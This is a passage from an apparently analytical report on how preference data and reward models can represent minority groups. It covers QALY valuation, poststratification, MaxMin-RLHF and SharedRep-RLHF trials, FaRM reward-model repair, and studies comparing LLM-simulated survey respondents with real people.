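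$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, $\sigma$ is 10 and people who rely on imagination are typically wrong by 20 points. One stranger's report gives a typical error of about 14 points and the average of ten reports gives 10.5, so both are more accurate than imagination. If tastes vary more and $\sigma$ is 20, one report gives an error of 28 points and the average of ten gives 21. Imagination is then slightly more accurate than the average of ten, and even the average of a thousand would only match it.

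More reports therefore help only up to a point, after which the developer needs reports from people who resemble the user. People with a new disability may have much less in common than the students in the speed-dating experiment, who were probably alike in many ways. According to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert also warns that the other person's experience has to be recent. The magazine's example is a passenger who has just stepped off a cruise ship. Smith and colleagues' former colostomy patients may show what happens when memories are older.

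### Predicting choices for people who cannot answer

Some patients can't report anything because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. Doctors then often ask relatives what the patient would have chosen, and some bioethicists have proposed using computer models to predict this. One way to test either approach is to have people who can still communicate choose treatments for various hypothetical situations, then check whether their relatives or the model predict the same choices.

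Such a test measures agreement with a choice the person has only imagined. A healthy man might say he would refuse dialysis because life on it would be wretched. If his wife predicted that answer, the test would count her as accurate, even if he would have been content after a year of treatment. A model that predicted his answers perfectly would also reproduce his mistake about life on dialysis.

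His right to refuse treatment, even for mistaken reasons, is a good reason to follow his stated wishes anyway. But agreement with those wishes is not evidence of what his life on dialysis would be like. A developer who tests a value model by how often it predicts annotators' choices faces the same limitation. High accuracy shows that the model has learned what annotators would choose, including their errors about experiences they have never had.

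### Whose values should health agencies use?

Health agencies have had to decide whether to trust patients or the public to value states of health. They use these values to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), multiplying the years people spend in a state of health by its value. Ten years at a value of 0.5 count as five QALYs.

The choice can change which treatments look worthwhile. Suppose the public gives a condition a value of 0.5 and patients give it 0.7. Each treatment below affects ten years of life:

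| Treatment | QALYs gained, using the public's values | QALYs gained, using patients' values |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the condition | 5 | 3 |
| Adds ten years of life with the condition | 5 | 7 |

Patients' values make the life-extending treatment look better and the cure look worse, so using them doesn't always benefit patients. With the average gap of 0.05 that Peeters found, each figure would change by only half a QALY.

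*A utility valuation study assessing the impact of postprandial glucose control* (2018) surveyed the general public in the United Kingdom but people with diabetes in Sweden, because the agencies that assess treatments in the two countries have different requirements about whom to ask.

*Whom should we ask?*, a review of the dispute, collected arguments from 82 articles. Supporters of patients' values argue that the public overlooks adaptation and has to rely on incomplete descriptions. Supporters of the public's values reply that everyone pays for health care and might need it one day, and that patients have an interest in the outcome. *Health outcomes in economic evaluation* (Stamuli, 2011) also identifies adaptation and self-interest as the main weaknesses of the two sources. According to the table, self-interest could push patients' answers either way. Patients hoping for a cure would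 gain by overstating how bad their condition is, while patients who need a life-extending drug would gain by understating it.

A deeper objection to using patients' values is that people who have adapted may understate what they have lost. A man who can no longer walk may take up chess and eventually stop missing his hikes. If he now gives his condition a value of 0.95, an agency could conclude that restoring his ability to walk is worth very little, and so use his success in coping as a reason not to help him.

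One reply is that adaptation often makes life better. If the man really enjoys chess, his life contains something good that a healthy person imagining paralysis would leave out. Another is that patients can still recognise a loss after their mood has recovered. The dialysis patients in the 2005 study were about as happy as healthy people, but patients in the 1978 research rated their quality of life at only 0.56. The studies involved different patients, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that patients can feel all right and still think they have lost something. Riis and colleagues point out that people also care about meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with their mood.

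Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, discuss the underlying conflict between two kinds of value. *Decision utility* is the value people reveal through their choices, which the time trade-off measures. *Experience utility* is how good or bad their lives feel, which the beeping handheld computers measured. A loss can be large by one measure and very small by the other, so a developer has to decide which kind of utility a value model's scores are supposed to represent.

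The reply about patients' continuing sense of loss is strongest for people who remember life before their condition, and much weaker for someone deaf from birth. If he says he has lost nothing, he may have adapted so completely that he can't recognise a loss, or he may be right, and his mood is consistent with either explanation.

The case for asking patients is stronger for a chatbot that advises people already living with a condition than for a health agency. A reply about planning a holiday around dialysis uses no public money, so taxpayers have no special claim to judge it, and patients who rate such replies have little to gain by exaggerating. A user who is still deciding whether to start dialysis needs more than patients' judgements. Current patients can describe what the treatment is like after three years, but they may be too optimistic about life without the disease.

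## Trials of statistical corrections for under-represented groups

When a pool contains too few members of some group, a developer who knows the group's true size can correct for the shortage without collecting new judgements. Other corrections infer the groups from people's choices, or estimate a small group's values partly from everyone else's. Each correction makes up for limited information with an assumption about people, and works only as well as that assumption holds.

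### Counting some judgements more than others

Survey researchers correct unbalanced samples by *poststratification*. They sort people into groups and give each member of group $s$ the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ is its share of the sample. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and notes that recording details about annotators makes this kind of weighting possible.

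In the example of the two pasta sauces, with 1,000 judgements, the halal-keepers in group 2 are 25% of users but supplied only 50 judgements, so each of theirs gets a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5. Each of group 1's 950 judgements gets a weight of 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. The weighted share choosing the wine sauce falls from 66.55% to 52.75%, and the fitted gap falls from +0.69 to +0.11, the value it would have in a pool with the right proportions.

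Weighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few judgements. A common rule of thumb converts the weights into an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{950 \times 0.79^2 + 50 \times 5^2} \approx 543$$

The 1,000 weighted judgements are therefore worth about 543 from a balanced pool.

| Group 2's share of 1,000 judgements | Weight for group 1 | Weight for group 2 | Effective sample |
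|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 800 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 2.50 | 800 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 5.00 | 543 |
| 1% | 0.76 | 25.00 | 147 |

The rule is exact for a question that splits both groups evenly. It understates how reliable the result for the wine is, because group 2 is nearly unanimous and even 50 judgements show its view clearly. But the rule also assumes that a different person made each judgement. If two people made all 50 of group 2's judgements, each would supply an eighth of the total weight.

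A developer can apply the weights either when fitting the model or by copying judgements. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes copying. In the example, three copies of each judgement from group 1 and 19 of each from group 2 would give exactly the right proportions. The dataset would grow to 3,800 judgements but still contain only 50 real choices by halal-keepers.

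Reweighting corrects only the groups' proportions, so the wine still comes out ahead, although the average of the groups' own gaps (−0.51) favours the stock. If group 2 supplied no judgements, its weight would be undefined (0.25 divided by zero).

### Filling in small combinations of traits

Weighting on several traits at once requires detailed population figures and a large pool of people. *balance* (2023), which describes software for weighting samples, explains that poststratification aims to match the population's joint distribution, but the figures for this may not exist. A developer would have to know how many users both keep halal and are over 65, not just the total for each group. Ten traits with three values each make 59,049 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 people would leave almost all of them empty.

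Pollsters often correct for under-represented groups with *multilevel regression with poststratification*. They first fit a regression that predicts people's answers from their traits. The regression is "multilevel" because it treats combinations of traits as related, and pulls an estimate based on very few people towards the estimates for related combinations. They then weight the predictions by each combination's share of the population.

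Suppose the pool contains two halal-keepers over 65, and one of them chose the wine. Taken alone, they suggest a figure of 50%. If younger halal-keepers choose the wine 1% of the time, and the regression treats that figure as worth 20 people, a simplified version of the estimate is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.50 + 20 \times 0.01}{2 + 20} \approx 5.5\%$$

With no halal-keepers over 65, the estimate would be 1%, based entirely on the younger ones. The method can therefore estimate answers for a combination of traits that nobody in the pool has, provided the pool includes people with each trait. If the pool had no halal-keepers of any age, the regression would have no data on how keeping halal affects the choice, and would predict that they choose the wine about 70% of the time, like everybody else. A careful statistician would attach a very wide margin of error to that prediction.

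Both kinds of poststratification also assume that the recruited members of a group resemble the members who were not recruited. Suppose halal-keepers who join an English-language hiring site are more relaxed about cooking wine, and choose it 20% of the time instead of 1%. The weights would not change, but the corrected gap would be +0.30 instead of +0.11, and no one could detect the error from the preference dataset.

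Broad labels make this assumption harder to satisfy. Some Muslims cook with wine, and some people who avoid it are not Muslim. In the DICES safety ratings, agreement was low even within the group that agreed most, so a large weight on a demographic label may mostly magnify the views of a few individuals. The developer would do better to ask annotators about their diet and weight their judgements by the answers. But a census seldom records who avoids alcohol in food, so the developer may have to guess their share of the population.

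### A separate reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved that one reward model cannot match two different groups, propose fitting several. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, can find the groups without any demographic labels:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for, and starts with one reward model for each.
2. An algorithm assigns every annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's choices.
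3. It refits each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
4. It then calculates the average score that each group would give to the language model's current responses, and finds the group with the lowest.
5. It adjusts the language model to raise that group's score, checks again which group is lowest, and continues.

The last two steps look for the language model $\pi$ that achieves

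$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathrm{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_u(x,y)$ is group $u$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the average runs over prompts and responses. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The developer needs several choices from each person to infer groups in this way. Suppose the pool has 950 people from group 1 and 50 from group 2, and both reward models are already exactly right. If everyone judges the sauces once, the 30% of group 1 who pick the stock look more like halal-keepers than like their own group. The algorithm would assign these people, about 285 in all, to group 2, where they would far outnumber the real members. If each person instead made four separate judgements about wine, the algorithm would assign only about eight members of group 1 to group 2.

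### What the worst-off group would be served

A rule that protects the worst-off group won't necessarily choose the stock, though one would expect it to. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that people's comparisons fix each group's scores only up to a constant, and a different constant could easily change which group appears to be worst off, and therefore which option the rule chooses.

The table shows the result under three ways of setting the zero point. All three use the same gaps, +0.85 for group 1 and −4.6 for group 2, and leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

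| Response that scores zero | What the language model would recommend |
|---|---|
| The stock, for both groups | The stock every time |
| The wine, for both groups | The wine every time |
| The midpoint between the two, for each group | Each sauce half the time |

When the wine scores zero for everyone, switching from it to the stock would raise group 2 from zero to 4.6 but lower group 1 from zero to −0.85, so the rule keeps the wine. With midpoints at zero, recommending each sauce half the time gives both groups an average of zero, and recommending either sauce more often lowers one group's average.

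Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every group's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with limits on the weights. This makes the comparison between groups well defined, but it doesn't establish that two groups with the same score are equally satisfied, which a developer needs to know to help the worst-off.

The rule also compares groups by their averages over all prompts. If one request in 50 involves wine, and group 2 loses 4.6 on each of those, its average falls by only 0.09. Another group that is slightly dissatisfied with the tone of every answer could count as worse off, and the halal-keepers would keep getting answers that include wine. Someone who has lost their sense of smell would have the same problem, since most of their requests don't involve smell.

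### Trials of MaxMin-RLHF

The first trial used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to write film reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues constructed the preference data so that 80% came from a majority that wanted positive reviews and 20% from a minority that wanted short ones. Training with an ordinary reward model produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two wishes are compatible, so this trial was easier than a case where they conflict, such as the choice between wine and stock.

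A larger trial used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups whose members GPT-4 simulated. Each pair supplied 60 simulated users for training, split evenly. The algorithm had sorted all the users correctly by its fourth round. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging them by each group's preferences. These are the win rates for the group that was in the minority at ten to one:

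| Pair of groups | One reward model, 10:1 | One reward model, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary-school or PhD level | 45% | 52% | 60% |
| Second pair | 46% | 54% | 56% |
| Third pair | 45% | 53% | 56% |

The other group in each pair had win rates between 54% and 58% in all these conditions, so MaxMin-RLHF did not help one group by sacrificing the other.

MaxMin-RLHF's training users were apparently split evenly, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on an even split than with models trained on unbalanced pools, the contrast Chakraborty and colleagues emphasise. Moving from an unbalanced pool to an even split accounts for 80% and 72% of the improvement in the second and third pairs. Reweighting an unbalanced pool could provide much the same balance, with some loss of precision. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage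 points, so MaxMin-RLHF's remaining advantage could be chance in any one pair, although it appears in all three.

### Whether to favour the worst-off

Chakraborty and colleagues take their goal from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which maximises the utility of whoever has least. A developer may reasonably reject that moral position, but treating every judgement equally is also a moral position. *Beyond the Binary* (2024), which proposes a different way of training reward models, describes its uniform weighting as utilitarian and says its framework could accommodate other ideas of distributive justice.

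The egalitarian rule gives absolute priority to the worst-off group. Suppose a change would raise that group's average score by 0.1 and lower every other group's by 2, without making any of them the new worst-off. MaxMin-RLHF would favour the change even if the worst-off group made up only 1% of users. A developer who finds that excessive could give worse-off groups extra weight while still counting the others, though someone would have to decide how much.

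Absolute priority is particularly risky when an algorithm has inferred the groups. A cluster of annotators who clicked at random would look like a group with no preferences, and no response could raise its score by much. If that score were the lowest, the algorithm would keep optimizing for this group, with little effect, and neglect everyone else. The rule also protects groups rather than individuals, so it doesn't help a badly served person in a satisfied group.

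### Learning what groups have in common

A separate reward model for a small group is trained on few judgements. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review trial with minorities of different sizes, and found that the minority's scores got worse as its share of the data shrank. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups' scores were nearly equal only once the minority made up about 20% of the data. Below that share, the method was optimising for a group whose preferences it had learned badly.

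Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, learns some of what each group values from everybody's judgements. It represents group $u$'s reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = \big\langle \phi(x,y),\; B\,w_u \big\rangle$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a long list of numbers that describes the prompt and response. The matrix $B$, which the algorithm learns from the whole pool, condenses this list into a few traits. The weights $w_u$ measure how much the group cares about each trait, and they add up to 1.

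Suppose the algorithm finds two traits that correspond to rich flavour and freedom from alcohol. (Real traits come without names.) The wine sauce scores 1.5 higher than the stock on flavour and 5 lower on freedom from alcohol. If group 1 puts 0.9 of its weight on flavour and 0.1 on avoiding alcohol, its gap is

$$0.9 \times 1.5 - 0.1 \times 5 = +0.85$$

Group 2 might have weights of 0.06 and 0.94, which give a gap of −4.61. If each response has 1,000 features, MaxMin-RLHF would have to learn 1,000 numbers about group 2 from its 50 judgements. SharedRep-RLHF could learn the two traits from all 1,000 judgements and use group 2's 50 to estimate its weights on them.

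This works to the extent that the groups share the traits. Some members of group 1 might avoid alcohol because they are pregnant or cooking for children, and their choices would help the algorithm recognise alcohol as a trait. If nobody outside group 2 cared about alcohol, the majority's judgements would contain no information about it, and the algorithm would again depend on the 50.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset rather than the size of the group. The bound can't be right as published, because it would also cover a group that had made no judgements, and nothing would determine that group's weights. A complete bound would need a second term that depends on the group's own judgements. That term could still be small, since learning a handful of weights takes far fewer judgements than learning a thousand.

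The algorithm also has to identify the worst-off group correctly. In the analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, the number of judgements that is enough to guarantee this grows with the inverse fourth power of the difference between the groups, so halving the difference multiplies the number by about 16.

### How SharedRep-RLHF performed

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. They used a version of GPT-2 to write the reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 30% of their weight to brevity and 70% to positive sentiment. For the mathematics problems, the researchers used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Both groups gave 20% of their weight to correct answers. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to Socratic explanations, which lead the reader through a problem by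 asking questions.

A formula calculated each group's true score for every answer. These scores determined which of two answers the group "preferred". A model trained directly on the true scores reached an average minority score of 0.81 for reviews and about 0.41 for mathematics.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
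|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better for the minority in every test on reviews, and in mathematics whenever the minority's share was 10% or less. Its largest gain in win rate, 20 percentage points, came in mathematics with a 5% minority. In that test, its answers outscored those of the model trained on true scores 25% of the time, compared with 5% for MaxMin-RLHF. A method that matched that model would win about half the time, so SharedRep-RLHF remained well behind it even where it improved most.

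In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better than SharedRep-RLHF for larger minorities. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the majority did worse as a result. That fits the result for a 20% minority, where the majority scored 0.52 with MaxMin-RLHF and 0.60 with SharedRep-RLHF. But with a 15% minority, MaxMin-RLHF was slightly better for the majority too, at 0.54 against 0.53. Once a group has enough judgements of its own, representing its preferences through a few shared traits may do more harm than good.

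The mathematics results are also erratic. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority scored much worse when it made up 5% of the data than when it made up 1%, and the published margins of error are far too small to explain the difference. Those margins probably don't include variation between training runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

A third task used Anthropic's dialogue data and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority gave 70% of its weight to harmlessness. The majority was the worse-off group in this task. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.04 under MaxMin-RLHF to 0.02, but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33. It therefore did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at the stated goal of helping whichever group had the lowest score. Mukherjee and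 colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and stress that win rates changed by only one or two percentage points.

All the minorities in these trials were constructed rather than made up of real people. This is useful because the researchers know what each group wants and can check whether a method has found it. But the designs also made the groups unusually simple. In both main tasks, Mukherjee and colleagues gave the two groups a common trait, which their method exploits, and told the algorithm who belonged to which group. Real groups overlap, and age or ethnicity predicts an individual's ratings poorly. A method that separates a preference for short reviews from a preference for cheerful ones might not find such clear divisions in a real pool.

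### Repairing a finished reward model

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tried to correct reward models after training and checked the result against ratings by real people. They first measured how often nine reward models agreed with PRISM participants about which of two answers was better. For each of nine traits, they defined the disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest group agreement rates.

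Religion had some of the largest disparities, from 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the reward model. Gender disparities were between 1 and 6 points. Part of this difference is likely due to chance, because a trait with many small groups will produce a wider range than a trait with a few large ones. For one reward model, a religious disparity of 10 points was not statistically significant.

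They also asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and scored the answers. On average, the answers written for non-religious people scored −6.3, those for Muslims −7.1 and those for Buddhists −7.2. Li and colleagues then used pairs of such answers to adjust two reward models, with a method they call FaRM. It minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{E}\big[(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2))^2\big]+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

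where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two groups' answers to the same question, and $\theta_0$ is the reward model's original set of parameters. The first part pushes the two scores together, and the second limits how far the parameters can move. At $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes. At $\lambda = 0$ a reward model could satisfy the formula perfectly by giving every response the same score.

| | Gemma-based, before | Gemma-based, after | Llama-based, before | Llama-based, after |
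|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average disparity | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The average disparity fell by a little over 40% in both cases. The other rows show scores for general ability at judging responses, all of which also fell. Li and colleagues call this a slight compromise of about 8%. It looks more serious for the Llama-based model, whose shortfall from a perfect score on difficult chat rose from 15 points to 26. They also tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the version that did best on the test data, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

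A smaller disparity can mean that the reward model serves neglected groups better or that it serves favoured groups worse. A model that picked at random would agree with everybody half the time and have no disparity. Li and colleagues say that agreement improved for groups that had been badly matched and may have fallen slightly for some that had been well matched. Without the sizes of both changes, it is hard to know how much each contributed to the smaller disparity.

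FaRM also has the odd goal of making scores equal. In the pasta sauce example, it would give the wine and the stock the same score, which would be an improvement for group 2 but would not train the language model to offer halal-keepers the stock. Equal scores make more sense for a controversial question on which a chatbot should not take sides. Even then, the method depends on how well GPT-4o can write what a Buddhist or a retired person would say.

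### Recruiting the people who are missing

Collecting more judgements from a small group makes all these corrections easier. The first table in this section shows that a developer can reasonably recruit more of the group than strict proportions require. If group 2 supplies half the judgements and the developer then weights those judgements down, the effective sample for the whole population is 800, the same as when group 2 supplies 10%. But the developer has 500 judgements from halal-keepers instead of 100, enough to train a much better separate reward model for them.

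When a large and varied pool of annotators is available, an algorithm can help decide whom to ask. Ordinary *active learning* saves money by choosing the most informative items for people to label. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) extends this to choosing the annotators, with three strategies that favour diverse ones. Across three datasets, the approach was most effective at reducing the number of labels needed when many annotators were available. The strategies that most actively sought different labels helped to represent minority views, especially early in training.

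These corrections can also give a minority view too much weight. If nine people find a joke harmless and one finds it offensive, a strategy that tries to collect every label equally often could make opinion look evenly divided. The dissenter may belong to a group that the joke insults, or may have chosen the wrong label by mistake. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning* acknowledges this sensitivity to small minorities and to noise. Asking the same person again later would help distinguish a real objection from a mistake.

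Active learning chooses among people the developer can already reach, so finding people with a rare experience usually requires screening for it. If one person in a thousand has lost their sense of smell, finding 20 of them would take about 20,000 screening questions. At a minute per person and the £9 an hour that PRISM paid, screening would cost roughly £3,000 before any recruitment site fees. This is only an estimate, but it is a small fraction of the half a million dollars that Lambert gives for a modest contract with a data vendor. If each of the 20 people then judged 50 pairs of recipes, the developer would have 1,000 relevant judgements.

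Recruiting through a patients' association would be cheaper still, though its members may have found the loss harder than people who never joined. The developer would also need candidate responses worth choosing between, including some that rely on texture and temperature. Screening has to begin with a question about a particular experience. A developer who didn't know that people can lose their sense of smell would not think to ask about it, and would not learn of it from the 20,000 answers.

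## Comparisons of simulated respondents with real ones

A developer could screen 20,000 people to find 20 who have lost their sense of smell, or could prompt a language model to answer as someone who has lost it and collect 1,000 judgements the same afternoon. The language model is then a labelling model whose prompt describes the person it stands in for. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two common ways to write the description. One lists characteristics such as age, gender and education. The other makes a "digital twin" of a particular person from their earlier survey answers, interviews and other records.

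Simulating respondents is cheap and fast, lets a developer choose the exact make-up of the pool, and spares annotators from reading distressing material. It may also add information that the pool lacks, because a language model's training text probably includes a good deal of writing by people who can't smell.

In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün trained a small Llama model on the preferences of 5,000 simulated "villagers", whose traits were modelled on US census figures and personality studies. Each villager judged responses to ten everyday worries, giving 50,000 preference pairs for training through direct preference optimisation. More educated villagers appeared to gain more from the training, but the estimated effect was only 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. With so many simulated people, even an effect that small was statistically significant.

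Llama also judged the results, so the researchers hid or shuffled the villagers' profiles to check for circularity. The pattern by education and type of worry held. But this check can't show whether real people with the same traits would have made the same choices, and the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), published in September, makes this comparison for opinion polls. Pew's researchers took three surveys that Americans had answered between January and April 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate the respondents, 6,700 in the first survey, 3,398 in the second and 4,981 in the third. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how they did it:

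1. Each twin's prompt contained the real person's background, including income, religious attendance, county of residence and voting history.
2. It also contained 71 answers that the person had given in a survey in 2025.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, added a short note on what these facts implied about the person.
4. Claude answered the new survey one question at a time, with its previous answers in the prompt and the questions in the order that the real person had seen.

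Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points, and by over 15 points on about 28% of questions. In the worst cases, nearly all simulated respondents gave the same answer. For example, Pew Research Center reports that 98% of simulated Americans said China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, 56 points above the real share.

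The twins also tended to avoid the most extreme answers. While 23% of Americans think abortion should be legal in all cases and 11% think it should be illegal in all cases, the figures among the twins were 13% and 0%, although the total in favour of legal abortion was almost exactly right. On 47% of questions, at least one answer was chosen by none of the twins, which never happened with real respondents.

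This is a serious fault for a developer trying to fill a gap in a pool, because the missing group may matter for its firm views. If simulated people who keep halal only preferred a little less wine in their food, adding them would hardly change the sauce's score.

A simple correction, such as stretching every scale, wouldn't work either. For most of the 13 national issues listed, the twins chose "a very big problem" more often than real people did. The direction of the error also depends on the model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares Claude with GPT-5.1 on the January survey. The average errors were similar, at 11.4 points for Claude and 13.3 for GPT-5.1, but 100% of GPT-5.1's respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% of Claude's and 69% of real Americans.

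The twins also gave little warning of their errors. Real people chose "not sure" about four times as often as the twins did. A human annotator who has never lost their sense of smell may at least admit to guessing what it is like.

Pew's researchers acknowledge that asking a model directly for a whole population's percentages is generally more accurate than adding up individual answers. They chose twins to see where simulation goes wrong, so Claude Opus 4.6 could probably achieve an error smaller than 12 points, and newer models may do better.

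### Which groups the twins misrepresent

These are average errors for some of the groups in Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026):

| Group | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| White | 12.5 |
| Asian | 13.5 |
| Hispanic | 13.9 |
| Black | 15.1 |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 16.1 |
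| College graduates | 11.9 |
| High school or less | 13.6 |

Real results are noisier for small groups, but this can't explain much of the pattern. Adding independent sampling noise of three points to an error of 12.5 would raise the total to only about 12.9. People who seldom or never use the internet were also among the worst represented, as one would expect if the model learned about people mainly from what they write online.

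The error for all adults is smaller than the error for either party, so some of the mistakes about Democrats and Republicans must cancel out. A developer who checked only the overall results would therefore overestimate the simulation's accuracy for the groups whose answers it was meant to supply.

Some of the errors were stereotypes. Among real Hispanic adults, 42% said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 25% of other adults. The simulated figures were 97% and 22%. The gap grew from 17 points to 75, almost entirely because the simulation overstated interest among Hispanic adults.

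### Insiders and outsiders

A simulated group member's answers might resemble what members say about themselves or what other people imagine they would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024; published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025). For each identity, they collected free-text answers from members of the group, from outsiders speaking about or as a member, and from four language models told to speak from that perspective. They used six measures of similarity to see whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

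When asked what it is like to have a certain identity in America, the models gave answers for people with impaired vision that were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to real members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On political questions, the models' answers for women and members of Generation Z were also closer to outsiders' imitations. When asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border, although the real group included people who were only colour-blind.

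Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that online text rarely records who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone sighted, so a model trained on it learns largely what sighted people think. If the same is true of dialysis, a simulated patient would repeat healthy people's mistaken belief that patients are miserable. The developer would then have outsiders' guesses from both the annotators and the model.

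The simulated answers were also less varied than the real ones for nearly every identity, model and measure, which fits the sameness that other researchers have found in models' answers. Raising the randomness setting made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre helped, since authors' names appear beside their writing more often than their race does. This method wouldn't work for simulating people who can't smell, because no name indicates that.

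The four models date from 2023, so the same counts may not hold today. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist as long as models learn by predicting online text, but they make no claim about models trained on text that records its authors' identities.

They found no such problem when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rewrite something more positively, which is closer to ordinary annotation. This was because the groups' answers hardly differed on those tasks, which also left little for simulation to add.

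### Simulations built from interviews

The best results come from knowing much more about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised with Claude Opus 5.5), Park, Zou and colleagues collected two-hour spoken interviews with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer asked about their lives and their views on society, and followed up on their answers. The participants also filled in surveys. Claude then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, without having seen those answers.

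| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Nobody can expect a simulation to match people better than they match themselves, so the useful range runs from 59.3% to 79.5%. Demographic traits cover about 5% of that range, and the interview and survey together cover about two thirds. This is an impressive result for the interviews, but a poor one for the simpler method, in which a developer provides only a demographic description such as "a 70-year-old Muslim woman".

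The richer simulations were also fairer in some respects. The gap in accuracy between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, about the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered when asked the same questions twice. The spread of simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the real spread. But in games with real money at stake, the interviews did not improve the predictions, and no version predicted people's choices better than using the average choice as the prediction.

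Simulations also do fairly well at predicting the results of experiments. The economist Steve Bickley describes research in *Nature*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulations usually got the relative sizes of the effects right, but even the best-informed ones exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of about five.

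A developer can't build these simulations without interviewing the people who are missing. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and at that price a developer could hire them to judge recipes instead. Interviews make sense if the developer wants to reuse them. Interviewing twenty people without a sense of smell would cost $1,200, and the simulations of them could then judge thousands of recipes. An interview shorter than the full two hours might be enough, since accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

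But the interview would have to cover the right subject. Park and colleagues estimate that their interview directly stated the answers to about one in ten questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. If an interview never covered food, the twin's answers about losing one's sense of smell would depend on what the model already associated with that loss. Twenty twins would also represent only twenty people, however faithful they were.

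### Predicting what a community prefers

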